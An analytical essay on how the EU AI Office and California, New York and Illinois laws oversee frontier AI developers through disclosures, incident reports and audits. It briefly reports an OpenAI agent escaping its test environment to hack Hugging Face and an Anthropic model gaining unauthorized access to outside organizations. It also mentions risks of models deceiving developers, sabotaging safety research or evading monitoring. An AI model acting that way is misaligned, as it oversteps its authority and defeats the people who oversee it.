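The AI Office got its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

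The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions on Article 55. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered both safety and copyright.

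The AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer, after finding that the documents the companies had shared voluntarily were insufficient. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting, adds that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

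These reports describe requests for information, the mildest of the office's powers. Using the stronger ones will take expertise and staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of many AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. These include systems that a company builds on its own model and those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The office can inspect the premises of the companies behind these systems and appoint independent auditors to help it monitor compliance. The power to appoint auditors is the closest the Act comes to an audit of a frontier developer, but the office doesn't have to use it, and it doesn't cover the duties in Article 55.

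For systems like ChatGPT's search function, the amendments treat the risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act as the starting point. The amendments also let regulators use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. OpenAI could therefore have a say in whether the AI Office can use confidential evidence from its Digital Services Act audit.

### Is it better to report in confidence?

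There is a good case for sending the full report only to an expert regulator. A useful report on biological weapons would describe which dangerous questions the model answered well and which safeguards failed, which would help an attacker. A developer that expects journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers to read its report also has a reason to leave out embarrassing results. A regulator can compare reports from several companies, notice that one skipped a test and ask why. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so companies have less excuse for withholding information.

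Publication doesn't guarantee candor either, as the online platforms' risk assessments show.

But confidentiality doesn't make the evidence more reliable. The developer chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes the report. The AI Office can ask about what is in the report, but it may not know what is missing, especially for models that a company uses only internally. The full Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, and Kwon and Casper found that for internal systems the main document is the much more general framework. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit their plans and results before and during testing.

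The code requires developers to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. But 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may be the best source of information that a company leaves out.

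Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three scales, with the lowest grade as the overall result. One scale measures the auditor's independence, another whether the auditor relies on AI that shares components with the system it is checking, and the third how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. An outside firm that the developer pays gets a 2 for independence. If it relies on logs that the developer controls, it gets a 1 for evidence, so the audit gets at most a 1 overall. By this logic, hiring a more independent evaluator won't help much if the developer still supplies the evidence.

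The AI Office could improve the evidence without a new law. Where a report leaves doubts about compliance, the Office could use its evaluation power to repeat a few of the developer's tests, chosen without warning, and compare the results. Even a small team could do this for a handful of models a year, and every developer would write its report knowing that its tests might be repeated.

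## California and New York's frontier laws, with published assessments and no audit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety policy, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, although earlier drafts of both did. In February 2026 a watchdog group used OpenAI's published documents to accuse the company of breaking SB 53, but the documents alone weren't enough to determine whether it had.

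### Which developers and risks the law covers

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

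The law is about catastrophic risks. A risk qualifies if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
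- evade the control of its developer or user.

A billion-dollar attack in which a hacker uses a model but directs every step might therefore fall outside the definition. An earlier version also covered models that "assist in a cyberattack", according to *SB 53*, a July 2025 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### What developers have to write

| Document | When | Who gets it |
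|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The developer reviews it at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | The same office, in confidence |

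The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for deciding that a model could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and protection against theft of the model. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

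Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that developers typically publish with a new model.

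The July version of the bill would have required developers to explain why their evidence supported their conclusions, why they decided to release the model, and what the limits of their assessments were. They would also have had to disclose how long any outside assessor had access to the model and what the assessor wasn't allowed to say. The final law requires only a summary, so a developer can probably report that an outside firm tested for biological risks without mentioning that the firm had access to the model for only two days.

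The third document covers models that the company's own staff use, often before release. These models can also pose risks, for example by evading the company's monitoring. The July version would have made developers publish these assessments. The final law requires only summaries, which the public can't get through a records request. Because the law requires a summary of "any assessment", how much the state learns depends on how many assessments the developer's own framework requires.

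The duty to report incidents covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent probably didn't meet that test. OpenAI might still have had to report it if the agent had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July version of the bill, with the committee's amendments, also covered a loss of control that damaged property.

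### What takes the place of an auditor

SB 53 punishes developers for lying or breaking their promises, and it protects some of the employees who report them. It does not require an auditor to check whether developers' statements are true or whether they keep their promises.

The most important change is that a large developer now violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own framework. Previously, companies could ignore their own policies without breaking any law written to enforce them.

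The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption doesn't apply to the duty to follow the framework, so a developer that honestly misread its own policy could still be liable for breaking it.

Developers can remove information from the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions.

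The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and normally pass its reports to their officers and directors every quarter. An insider may know things that an auditor would never find, but whistleblowing is less regular than a yearly audit because it depends on an employee noticing a problem and deciding to risk their career to report it.

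The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. The fine alone is unlikely to worry a company of this size, though a serious breach could involve several violations, and the bad publicity might cost more than the fine.

The law doesn't make anyone responsible for checking whether developers comply. It doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to inspect a developer or demand the full assessments behind the summaries. The attorney general can act on a suspected violation, but will usually have to rely on someone else to report it.

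### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, and asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to propose an approach. The group published its report in June 2025, and the committee's July analysis quotes it at length.

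The report argues that because developers know the most about their models, the state should make them disclose what they know. It cites the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, as a warning. But disclosure can only reveal what developers know, and the report says they probably can't fully understand such a new and fast-moving technology by themselves, so it also calls for outside assessment. Thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. Their backgrounds are more varied, so they notice different problems, and they have no commercial stake in the results.

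The committee used this passage to argue for audits, but only its point about independence supports them. A compliance audit uses a small team from one firm with access to internal records, so it doesn't bring in thousands of people or a wide range of backgrounds. The points about numbers and backgrounds are reasons to let many researchers test the models, which SB 53 doesn't require either.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but serious harm may occur if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The report calls the law a critical first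 step, but says California still has to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Cuéllar also co-wrote the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic, so this is partly a defense by the people who designed the approach. The defense is reasonable but incomplete, because SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. This also matters for the evidence dilemma, because if nobody checks the evidence that companies disclose, legislators could base the next law on wrong claims.

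### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier AI framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model with that rating until safeguards are in place.

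One kind of safeguard stops people from misusing the model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and how automated monitors send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. A second kind protects against the model itself, in case it deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the second kind of safeguard, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The group said that the framework requires these safeguards for a model with a "high" cybersecurity rating, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

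OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had intended to require the extra safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI had found no such autonomy in its tests, and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI has also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

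The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't be sure that the new one fell short. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before releasing the model.

From the published documents, the critics could see the model's rating and compare what the framework promised for that rating with the safeguards OpenAI described. Within days of the release, they made a specific accusation that OpenAI had to answer.

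The documents couldn't settle the accusation, though. An investigator trying to establish what the disputed wording meant would want to see how OpenAI's staff had interpreted it before they knew this model's results. If they had always read it the way OpenAI now does, the company's explanation would be much more believable. Outsiders would need the detailed test results to judge the model's autonomy, and probably a better test than OpenAI says it has. They also couldn't be certain that the safeguards were missing, since a safety report doesn't necessarily describe everything a company does.

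The Midas Project's argument about autonomy gives a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because a model can lead every benchmark and still fall below a threshold. The group has a better case on the wording, since OpenAI wrote the rule and could easily have clarified it in the framework before it had a model to release. In OpenAI's favor, it seems to have applied the "high" rating partly as a precaution. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level.

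The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case as part of a pattern. The group tracks changes to the major companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, and concludes that companies tend not to keep their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project campaigns on this issue, so its reading of an unclear policy isn't neutral, but anyone can compare its claims with the published policies.

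California has not yet reported on the first year. Starting January 1, 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must report each year on critical safety incidents, and its attorney general must do the same for whistleblower complaints. Both reports will anonymize and combine information from all the companies, so they may show how many problems there were but not which companies had them.

### How the audit clauses disappeared

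When SB 53 reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025, it had no audit requirement. The committee added one on July 16, in a 9–0 vote and over the tech industry's objections, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to report on two questions:

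1. Had the developer substantially complied with its own safety policy?
2. Was any part of the policy too unclear to tell?

The developer would have had to give the auditor all the materials it produced under the act and anything else reasonably necessary. The audit team would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of AI models. The developer would have kept the full report, and the auditor would have sent a summary to the attorney general. An auditor that broke the rules could have been fined up to $10,000.

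The second question is a clever way to deal with vague policies. It would have fit the GPT-5.3-Codex case almost perfectly, since OpenAI itself called the wording ambiguous. An auditor could have pointed out the ambiguity before OpenAI had a model that depended on the wording, but in 2026 the first audits were still four years away.

The audit clause was gone by September 5. The committee's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), dated September 11, says the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The same round of changes made the assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, which, the analysis notes, leaves outside testers and auditors without protection under those rules. The legislature therefore weakened several of the substitutes for an audit at the same time as it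 dropped the audit itself.

The main argument against the audit was that the auditing industry wasn't ready. Commenters on the expert report's draft had pointed out that there were few outside evaluators, no settled standards, and many obstacles to model access. In New York, a group of organizations objected more broadly in a May 2025 letter published by the R Street Institute (2025), writing that the RAISE Act's testing rules, including yearly audits, would impose "unworkable burdens" on developers.

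The committee had already answered the first point in July. It chose 2030 to give the industry four years to grow, and argued that companies would have little reason to train auditors until a law created demand for them. It also compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams.

The committee was mostly right. A shortage of auditors is a reason to delay an audit, and the bill had already delayed this one. The lack of safety standards matters less, because the audit would have compared the company's conduct with its own policy, not a general safety standard. A better argument for removing the audit is that nobody in 2025 knew what a useful one would look like in 2030, and the legislature could add one after seeing a few years of disclosures, provided they were reliable enough to learn from.

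It is less clear when New York dropped its audit requirement. The May 2025 letter cites the bill's audit clause, section 1421(4). In June, after the legislature passed the bill, Crouse (2025) reported in *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* that it required third-party audits. California's July analysis also described an audit requirement, but it cited the bill's "A" version, not the later "B" version that became law. The committee's September analysis compares the two states' bills again and doesn't mention audits in New York's. The legislature may therefore have dropped the clause before its June 2025 vote. If not, New York removed it when it rewrote the act in 2026.

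The final text, New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, is a 2026 rewrite that repeals the earlier version and doesn't require an audit. Developers only have to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. Schwab points out in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that a company can meet this requirement equally well with rigorous evaluators or with consultants who tick boxes.

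State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who co-sponsored the original act, has since introduced a bill on outside verification. In the New York State Senate's text of the bill, the verifier would check whether a developer complies with its own framework, much as in California's abandoned clause.

### What New York requires from 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

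Most of it matches SB 53, including the framework, the transparency report, the ban on false statements and the confidential summaries on internal use. The main differences are:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Schedule for summaries on internal use, if not every three months | The developer sets it | The regulator must agree |
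| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No |

New York also sets up an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. Large developers must pay the office's running costs and file a statement naming their main owners and contacts. The office therefore has a budget and a list of the companies it supervises, and New York City never had such a regulator for its hiring law. Schwab complains that the office lacks technical expertise, but it could hire experts with the money developers pay.

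### Does publication make developers more careful or less candid?

Publication seems to make developers more careful about contradicting themselves, since they know outsiders will compare their system cards with their frameworks. Published thresholds also let outside experts test a model against the developer's own limits, if they can get access to it. The expert report predicted that disclosure combined with verification would create a "race to the top", because customers and critics could see which companies had fallen behind.

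But SB 53 also makes the framework legally binding, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Schwab argues that the same feature of New York's law rewards companies for writing undemanding frameworks. California requires companies to justify material changes to a framework, which at least draws attention to weakened promises, but it's easier for companies to be vague from the start.

The GPT-5.3-Codex case also shows that a company can get into trouble for being candid. OpenAI rated its model "high" without definitive evidence that the model deserved it, and the accusation depended on that rating. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have applied fewer safeguards and drawn less criticism. Other developers may conclude that they should avoid a high rating for as long as they can defend a lower one. The ban on misleading statements does little to prevent this, because either rating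 is usually reasonable in a borderline case.

Confidential reporting removes some of that pressure. The expert report distinguished general information about a model's risks, which companies can usually publish safely, from specific weaknesses, which need more care. In a letter quoted in the committee's September analysis, business groups still called the quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments could steal them from the state.

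The confidential summaries are still summaries, and only a few officials will read them. A developer might be more candid with the Office of Emergency Services than with the public, but it could also send a short, reassuring summary every quarter, and no outsider would see enough to object. In the Codex dispute, critics found the apparent contradiction using information available online, but they couldn't have found a similar one in how OpenAI uses its models internally.

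The best arrangement is probably to publish the thresholds, test results and reasons for release, and to keep only the dangerous details confidential. California's July version was close to this. An auditor could read the confidential parts and say publicly whether they support the published ones, so a company could be frank without asking everyone to take its word. Illinois started with the same kind of published framework and added a yearly audit.

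## Illinois, where a yearly audit is added to published assessments

Illinois is the first US state to make the largest AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Its assessment requirements are similar to those in California and New York. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which mainly requires the developer to write a safety policy and follow it. The audit should therefore catch many violations of the policy, but it probably won't catch weaknesses in the policy itself.

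### What starts in 2027 and what starts in 2028

The act uses the same thresholds as California's law, so most of its duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

| Duty of a large developer | Start |
|---|---|
| File a statement naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs | January 1, 2027 |
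| Publish a transparency report with each new model | January 1, 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | January 1, 2027 |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | January 1, 2028 |
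| Hire an auditor every year | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, if that is later |

Because the last two duties start together, an auditor hired in January 2028 would find almost no record of compliance with the framework duty. The act also doesn't specify which period an audit covers or when the auditor must finish, so the first reports might not appear until 2029. But developers already have frameworks because of California's law, so they could practice being audited. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests a trial audit before the duty begins.

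### Who can be the auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (May 11, 2026) contained the first draft of the audit clause, which required only that auditors follow "best practices". John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that it would not stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the audits, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

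A further *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, added the conditions that became law. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

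These conditions would rule out Curran's neighbor as an auditor, but the developer still chooses its auditor and no official has to approve the choice. If somebody noticed that a developer had hired an unqualified firm, the attorney general could argue in court, after the fact, that the required audit never took place.

The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer clearly counts, but it's less clear whether the rule would exclude an accounting firm that makes millions of dollars a year from advising the developer or reselling its chatbot. Illinois has no equivalent of the EU's limits on selling related services and on how long a platform can keep its auditor, though the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

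Unlike California's abandoned audit clause, the act also has no penalty for a careless or dishonest auditor. The fines fall only on developers.

### What the auditor can see

The developer must give the auditor all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. An auditor could ask for the raw results of a safety test, or for the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. New York City's hiring-tool auditors have no such right. But the Illinois clause mentions only materials, not interviews or use of the model, so a developer might refuse to let the auditor rerun a test.

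For security, the developer can also make the auditor read documents on its premises, and can restrict copying, removing, keeping or taking notes on them. These restrictions are reasonable because a file on how a model helped with a biological weapon would be dangerous if it leaked. But the act requires auditors to follow auditing standards, which normally require them to keep a record of the evidence behind their conclusions. A complete ban on notes would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. One solution would be to keep the auditor's notes in a secure room at the developer's office, as long as the developer couldn't alter them.

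### What the auditor checks

The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10 of the act. The narrower description in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) fits the text better than the one in Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), which describes an audit of compliance with the whole act.

Section 10 contains the duties to:

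- publish a framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish transparency reports
- send the state summaries of assessments on internal use
- avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about following the framework
- redact published documents only where necessary, and explain the redactions.

The duty to report incidents is in section 15, and whistleblower protections are in section 20. An auditor therefore doesn't have to check whether a developer reported an incident on time or punished an employee who complained, unless the developer's own framework makes promises about these subjects. This gap is odd, because an auditor with access to internal records could compare the company's list of incidents with the reports it sent to the state.

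The audit's omission of incident reporting might be a drafting mistake. Section 17 lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead, if Illinois recognizes them. One condition is that those rules require independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting, at least equivalent to those in the act. That wording suggests the drafters thought the Illinois audit covered incident reporting too.

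### What goes into the report, and what the state receives

The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10, describe and explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. The report lists the people who did the audit, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

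The act doesn't specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work before signing similar reports. It also doesn't address disclaimers of opinion. If the attorney general were investigating a developer, its auditor might decline to give an opinion, as BDO did on X's risk duties in the EU. But a report that skipped the framework would arguably not meet the act's requirements.

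The developer must publish a short summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, on the same broad grounds as in California, such as trade secrets and public safety.

Officials have no explicit right to see the full report, as DLA Piper also concludes. They can request access, but the developer can make the same redactions in their copy. The May 11 draft would have let officials see the report with only the redactions that federal law requires, but the May 19 draft removed this right. According to Capitol News Illinois, that week's amendments reflected requests and recommendations from the emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation. It isn't clear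 who wanted the right removed.

Officials might still get an unredacted audit report. The act exempts any they hold from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected that they would sometimes have one. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years, and could provide it voluntarily. The attorney general could probably demand it during a lawsuit, but might need the redacted passages to decide whether to sue.

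Dropping the officials' right to the full report was probably a mistake. Developers have good reasons to hide some findings from the public, but much weaker reasons to hide them from a few officials who already receive confidential summaries about internal use. If the state is worried about leaks, officials could read the report at the developer's office, under the same security rules as the auditor.

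A bad report doesn't require the developer to delay a model, accept the auditor's recommendations or even reply to them. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A report describing such a failure would give the attorney general much of the evidence for a lawsuit, and Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". That risk gives the audit some force, but also gives developers a reason to argue with the auditor over whether a deviation is "material", and to remove as much as they can from the copy that officials see.

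### Whether the auditor can judge the policy itself

Among other subjects, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and defining the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The act doesn't name a standard that developers must follow or limit how high a threshold can be, so these two requirements don't give the auditor a basis for judging the framework's quality.

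An auditor could fail a framework that has no thresholds, and probably also one with a circular threshold, such as "a model is dangerous if we decide that it is", because that doesn't define anything. The act gives the auditor no clear basis for failing a framework whose threshold is precise but too high.

Standards are more useful to the auditor if the developer commits to a particular one. For example, if a framework promises to follow a published security standard, the auditor can check each control in that standard. An auditor might also argue that a developer has to adopt any practice on which the industry agrees. Under that reading, audits would become stricter as standards improved, without a new law. The developer could reply that it only has to describe its approach, and the text seems to support the developer.

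The auditor has more freedom when it assesses internal controls. For example, it could report that the head of safety has no power to delay a release, even if the framework never promised that power. The act neither requires nor forbids comments on the thresholds, and the developer that hired the auditor might not welcome them.

### A safety test that came too late

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing, before release, whether each new model can help with biological weapons. In 2028, the developer releases a model early, on March 1, to beat a competitor. It runs the test on March 15, and the model passes.

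The transparency report is due by March 1, before there are any results to summarize. An honest developer would say that the test hadn't happened yet. A less honest one might leave out biological weapons, though a careful reader could notice the gap by comparing the report with the framework. Or it might write that it had "assessed the model under our framework and found no unacceptable risk". That would probably be misleading, but an outsider would have no way to know. If the developer added the results to its website in late March, later readers would see only that the model had passed. The act requires a summary of the assessment and its results, but not the date of the test.

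The auditor could ask for the test records and the release decision, and compare the dates. It would find that the developer had released the model two weeks before the test, in breach of its own framework. If it considered this a material deviation, it would have to explain what happened and why, and recommend a fix, such as a rule that nobody can approve a launch without the test results. It should also ask who approved this launch, to learn whether the company's controls work.

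The auditor should reject any argument that the deviation was immaterial because the model passed. The promise was meant to ensure that any danger was found before the public could use the model, and on March 1 the developer didn't know what the test would show.

The developer could not easily claim that the date of a test is a trade secret or a threat to public safety, so this finding should not be redacted. The attorney general could then seek a penalty for breaking the framework, and possibly another for a misleading transparency report. But this might happen a year or more after the release. If the model had failed the test, the audit would have come much too late to prevent harm. The audit's main value is that the developer would know in February that an auditor would check the dates.

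### A danger threshold that is too high

Now suppose the developer ran the test in February, as promised, but had set the threshold too high. In the test, novices attempt a harmless lab exercise that resembles a step in making a weapon. Without AI, 10% succeed. The framework treats a model as dangerous if it raises the success rate to 70%, although most outside experts would worry at 30%. The new model raises the rate to 50%.

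The developer can truthfully write in the transparency report that it tested the model before release and that the result was below its threshold. If it publishes the 50% figure, experts can object immediately. But it could probably also meet the summary requirement by reporting only that the model passed.

The auditor would confirm that the developer ran the test on time and compared the result with the right number, and would find no deviation. The audit could even make things worse, because the developer could advertise that an independent auditor had found it in compliance, and many people would take this to mean that the model was safe.

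The auditor might still catch the problem in two ways. The developer might have committed in its framework to follow an outside standard with a lower threshold. Or it might have claimed publicly that its threshold reflected expert opinion, while its files showed that most of the experts it consulted wanted a lower one. The auditor could then report a misleading statement. If neither were the case, the weak threshold would pass the audit.

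Publishing the framework does more good here than auditing it, because anyone who knows the subject can then criticize a 70% threshold. But discovering that a test was two weeks late requires access to internal records, which an auditor can have. These are good reasons to require both publication and audits, and to require developers to publish the actual numbers.

### Auditing a company against its own policy

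As the threshold example illustrates, an audit strengthens the incentive, already present in California's law, to promise less. Suppose one developer promises ten specific tests and runs nine, and another promises "appropriate testing" and runs three. The first developer's auditor has to consider reporting a deviation, while the second's has almost nothing to report, even though the first developer did three times as much testing.

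Existing frameworks already have this problem. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticizes several AI companies for making commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can satisfy without soliciting any.

Supporters often compare AI auditors to accounting firms, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* does. The comparison works for independence and access to records, but not for the criteria, since companies don't write their own accounting rules the way AI developers write the criteria for their audits.

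California's abandoned clause would have dealt with part of this problem by having the auditor say whether any part of the policy was too unclear to judge, but Illinois didn't include this. An auditor might be able to raise the issue anyway, because the act requires it to follow accepted auditing standards, and the international standard ISAE 3000 rules out vague criteria. An auditor that applied this rule strictly would report which promises it couldn't check. Experience in the EU suggests that many wouldn't, since EY accepted Meta's own definitions of unclear legal terms.

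There is still a reasonable case for the Illinois approach. Experts disagree about how to measure catastrophic risks, so a threshold written into law in 2026 might be wrong or out of date by 2028. The law firm Akerman calls the act "intentionally modest". Checking whether companies keep their promises is useful even if some are weak, and it should show which ones are too vague to check. The legislature could then tighten the rules with better evidence. The NYU center wants other states to go further and set standards for what counts as an adequate framework.

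An easier improvement would be for the state to require precise promises. Each developer would choose its own threshold but would have to specify a number, a test and a deadline. A developer could still choose a bad threshold, but everyone could see it, and the auditor could check whether the developer had kept to it.

### What supporters and AI companies wanted

Supporters mostly argued that developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own safety. According to Capitol News Illinois, Secure AI policy director Scott Wisor testified that three leading companies had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, AI safety experts said the law would be the country's leading check on the power of major AI companies. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab,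 supported the bill but called many of its requirements modest and worried that they might get "locked in" as the long-term norm.

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favor, weeks after backing rival Illinois bills. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans, while OpenAI backed a bill that didn't cover child safety.

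In the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary praised the audit because the state won't have to rely on companies "simply asserting" that they have complied. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists independent audits among the core elements of a common state standard that OpenAI hopes will lead to a federal one. But Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants states to leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts. Under that division, state auditors would check whether a company kept its promises, and federal testers would examine the models.

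The companies' support is evidence against the claim that nobody can comply, since they would have to pay the penalties if that were true. It is weaker evidence that the audit will be demanding, because the companies will write most of the criteria.

### The case that the audit is premature

Trade groups asked Pritzker to veto the bill. Bos (2026) wrote *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST* for NetChoice, the association that had sued over California's children's design code. She argued that the audit clause defines no methodology, sets no standards for what to assess and creates no system for certifying auditors, so developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. She asked the governor to at least strike the audit clause.

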